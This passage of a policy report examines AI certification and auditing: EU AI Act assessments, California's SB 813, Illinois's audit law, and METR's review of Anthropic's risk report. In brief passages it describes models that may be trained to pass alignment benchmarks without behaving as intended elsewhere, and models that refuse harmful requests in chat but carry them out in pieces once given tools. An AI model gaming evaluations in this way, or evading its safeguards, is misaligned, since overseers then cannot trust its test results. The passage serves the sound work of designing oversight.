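Some product laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products instead of using a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can still do this, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

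The regulation removed machinery from the products that Article 43 covers and obliged the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

### The new timetable and the supply of assessors

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

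Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unassessed for years, although its provider would have to forgo significant improvements to keep the exemption. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

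The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the AI standards in May 2023, and Jacobs and colleagues described them as still pending in an article published in July 2026. One draft, prEN 18285, would help notified bodies apply Annex VII consistently, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, prEN 18285 sets out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each of the Act's requirements.

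Assessors need time to prepare as well. In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation council accredited two large certifiers, DEKRA and BSI, for biometric AI, according to DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) and a BSI announcement (2026). BSI's accreditation is temporary. DEKRA described itself as authorised to assess remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation under the Act, but accreditation alone does not give a certifier that power. The German Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that a member state must also designate the certifier and notify the Commission and the other member states. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the bodies that have completed this process.

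The Bundesnetzagentur, one of the German authorities that will designate notified bodies, also writes that a notified body must be involved for every high-risk AI system. That overstates the law, since the Article 43 procedure for hiring tools does not involve one.

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned the Commission in 2025 that a shortage of assessors could delay the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members had an interest in easier terms, but the warning is credible because they had already experienced redesignation and queues after the medical device reforms.

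Regulation 2026/1744 is meant to shorten the process. An assessor that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for this. BSI argued in its comments on the proposal that a shared application should not override the AI Act's own requirements for notified bodies, including the ability to carry out tests themselves. Under the final text, applicants must meet the requirements of both laws.

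Notified bodies that already work under a product law can temporarily assess AI in those products if the authorities have checked points such as their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would run out about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. It helps manufacturers that want an early assessment, but notified bodies will probably need full designation by the time assessment becomes compulsory.

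A designation also limits what an assessor may work on. The new Annex XIV, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIV*, lists codes for the product law or biometric use and for the technology. The shop camera would fall under AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and probably AIH 0204 for machine learning that processes images and video. Generative AI has its own code, and agentic AI falls under a code for emerging technologies. The codes only set the scope of the assessor's work, so the assessor still needs a test to apply.

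### Private marks and management-system certificates

Certifiers are also selling AI certificates that no law requires. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, offers one based on the AI Act's requirements. According to a press release on PresseBox, the certificate helps manufacturers find out early how close they are to compliance, but it does not replace the legal declaration or allow them to use the CE mark.

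UL entered the field in October 2025 with UL 3115, a private scheme for products that contain AI. It gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, and its mark cannot replace an assessment under Article 43. The mark could still be useful. UL's original label had no legal force either, but insurers and inspectors looked for it. A private AI mark would need customers or insurers with a similar reason to insist on it, and they would need to know which software version the certifier had tested.

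A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, instead covers whether an organisation's AI management system meets the standard's requirements. That system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which the organisation develops or uses AI. The hiring company might have a procedure for comparing how its software ranks men and women before each release. The company could follow that procedure and pass the audit while selling software that ranks women unfairly, because its test was too weak or its managers had set the acceptable difference too high.

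Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, but Jacobs and colleagues note that accreditation to that standard alone does not show competence to assess a technical system. For Annex VII assessments, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because a notified body must examine the technical documentation as well as the quality system.

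An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still be useful evidence. Jacobs and colleagues' argument for auditing quality systems applies here too, since a company with good procedures is more likely to notice when its software starts to go wrong. But the certificate is issued to the company and can stay valid even if the company replaces every model it sells.

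## Certifying general-purpose AI models: new laws and the dispute over fit

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies build it into many products. The EU AI Act puts duties on the model's provider rather than requiring a certificate from a notified body. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The EU's code of practice for model providers requires an independent assessment in some situations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the rules on models, has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent the outside evaluators need to be, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI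 models*.

Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules, also added Article 75(1e) to the Act. This article makes the AI Office responsible for third-party assessment of certain high-risk systems that a provider has built on its own general-purpose model. If a model developer started selling a system that reads customers' emotions, for example, the AI Office could be responsible for its assessment. The assessment would cover the system and its stated purpose, but the model would still have no certificate of its own.

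### Auditor laws in California and Illinois

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors and sets no requirements for models. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, under which the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing how to measure them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

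No developer has to hire an IVO. A developer that does can pay market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The developer can still choose its auditor and pick a different one next time, which polluting plants in the Gujarat trial could not do. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

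An early version of the bill offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to prefer certificates that were easy to get.

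Legislators dropped the presumption and turned to a state commission. By June 2026, the bill directed the commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could know enough about healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the state standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed both removals in a letter to the bill's author.

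The remaining provisions resemble accreditation, since the state approves assessors but does not endorse models. But an accredited laboratory normally has a standard to test against, and California's working groups have not yet identified one. The law also defines an AI audit as a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Such an audit is closer to reviewing a manufacturer's procedures than to testing its products.

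A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

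Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audit report must explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it, state officials can read it, and the company publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, supported the law. Because each developer writes its own plan, however, a company could receive a favourable report for following a weak plan.

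### The four conditions applied to models

Testing a few samples of a product can support a certificate if the product has a defined use, the requirement is measurable, the test is repeatable, and later units match the samples. All four conditions are hard for general-purpose models to meet, though some are harder than others.

Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, makes this point and adds that there is little agreement about the key risks. One answer is to test for particular harms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A tester doesn't need to know how other people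 will use a model to check whether it helps a novice make a pathogen. UL's "worst treatment" tests worked in a similar way. Such tests could support a certificate covering one kind of harm. They could not show that a model is safe in general, and a hiring tool built on the model would still need its own assessment.

Some of these harms are also hard to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but training may have taught the models to do well on these tests without behaving as intended elsewhere.

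Supporters of testing can reply that standards tend to follow practice. UL tested products for nine years before it published its first standard. Anthropic argued similarly in 2024 that the way to learn which tests work was to build a prototype of the testing regime. This reasoning is reasonable for harms that happen often. Acetylene generators kept exploding, so insurers could see whether the approved ones exploded less often. Loss of control has no comparable record of accidents, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the tests.

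A model's test results also depend on the software around it. Fathom, a policy organisation that sponsored SB 813, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that OpenAI stresses how much a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and budget an evaluator gives it. Two laboratories that gave the same model different tools could therefore report different results. Fathom compares testing a model on its own to crash-testing an engine instead of a car.

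A standard could specify the setup, just as UL specified furnace temperatures for fire tests, and two laboratories might then get the same score every time. But for a dangerous ability, the setup that matters is the best one a determined user could build, and someone may build a better one after the certificate is issued. A low score therefore shows only that the testers did not bring out the ability.

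Updates are a problem for the fourth condition. Copies of the same model file are identical, so they don't have the manufacturing defects that individual kettles can have. But a developer can make the system around the model more dangerous without changing the model itself, by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or changing which requests go to which model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this "configuration drift" and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

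They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when a condition no longer holds. Software would monitor the parts that change quickly, and a new release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Auditors could also use statistical signatures to check that the model the public uses is the one they tested. This seems the most tractable of the four problems, but the solution would make certification an ongoing service. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, assessments were still one-off.

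### METR's opinion of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes reasoned opinions about risk instead of certificates. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was correct. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

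Anthropic would presumably have passed on a pass-or-fail scale. The reasons are more informative than the grade, because a buyer who saw only a mark would not know that the result depended partly on limited capabilities, which stop being a protection as soon as the company trains a more capable model.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. However, the public version of Anthropic's report omitted some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

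METR had far more access for two documents it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, but a second evaluator cannot check METR's reasoning from the published material. Back-checks like those that exposed Gujarat's auditors would require Anthropic to give another evaluator the same access.

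### Who should test, and against what

The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It argued that California was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed auditing or what an audit should cover. An applicant would not need a minimum level of experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, yet the state's designation would give it credibility with customers and courts. The alliance also feared that companies would buy voluntary audits as protection against lawsuits.

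The point about qualifications is strong, because buyers would learn little from a designation that is easy to get. But the alliance would prefer companies to run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments, which are forms of self-assessment. OpenAI belongs to the alliance, although its support for the Illinois law suggests that it does not oppose outside audits in general.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that California needed standards from independent experts and academics who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The August amendments removed the body that would have adopted those standards. Fathom wants separate parties to build the model, test it and set the standard. The government would decide how safe models must be, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would test them with their own tools. Fathom thinks verification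 should be compulsory for catastrophic risks. For ordinary harm to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system in which participating companies gain customers, legal clarity and access to insurance.

Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors and for having the federal government set only the method of the audit, without defining an acceptable outcome. The first criticism applies equally to the California law that Fathom sponsored. The second is hard to address for loss-of-control risk, because a government cannot set a meaningful limit on that risk until somebody knows how to measure it.

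CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public, though it does not reject such assessment altogether. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, even though hiring is a far better defined use than anything a general-purpose model offers.

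Fee rules cannot remove every source of pressure on an auditor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, a standard AI evaluators wrote for their own independence, has an employment check that misses pending job offers. He adds that the standard cannot stop evaluators from worrying that developers will deny them access after a harsh report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body could make evaluators less financially dependent on developers, much as the central fund did in Gujarat, but they would still need developers' cooperation to see confidential material.

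### Auditing the company

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should mainly examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company's overall risk. The auditor might examine the public product while the company runs a more dangerous version internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out in pieces once it has tools and a long task. Thieves may also be able to copy the model from a poorly protected research server and run it without safeguards, even if the public service is secure. An auditor therefore has to look at the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models.

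They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit can establish:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and limited internal information | Some honest errors |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, internal safety documents, staff interviews | More errors, but probably not fraud |
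| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and the authority to examine any concern | Subtle errors and some deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance | Any significant deception |

The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The scale discloses more than a certification mark does, because readers can learn from an audit's level which kinds of failure it would probably miss. Under the scale's own definitions, a company like the implant maker PIP might well have fooled an auditor at either of the two lower levels.

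Company audits do not require a defined use, but like management-system certificates, they have the weakness that a developer can faithfully follow an inadequate policy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards to audit against. They want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that supervises auditors of American public companies. The new body could hire a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, which would provide a check that work like METR's now lacks.

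### AI insurers

AI insurers could have the same kind of stake in accurate testing as the fire insurers who backed UL. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give insurers data for setting premiums, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses using audited models. Two of Brundage's coauthors work for that company and another works for UL Solutions, so they stand to gain if the idea succeeds.

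For now, though, some insurers are excluding AI-related harm from their policies, which leaves them no reason to pay for preventing it. Others sell dedicated AI cover. If claims are frequent and fairly small, as they might be for faulty code or bad advice from a chatbot, these insurers could tell whether customers with audited models cost less to insure once they have seen enough claims.

Catastrophic risks are a poor fit for this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance is most useful for the everyday risks of deploying AI, and less useful for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Fires were common enough for insurers to price the risk, and most destroyed only a few buildings. A failure in a widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day and cost more than their insurers could pay. If a disaster is large enough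 to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has less reason to care how much larger it gets.

Insurers would also need leverage over developers. A shop owner in 1900 who wanted insurance had to satisfy the insurer's inspector, but a well-funded AI company may be willing to operate without it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. That would put no pressure on developers that sell nothing to governments, and some, such as Safe Superintelligence, have not made selling to outside customers a priority.
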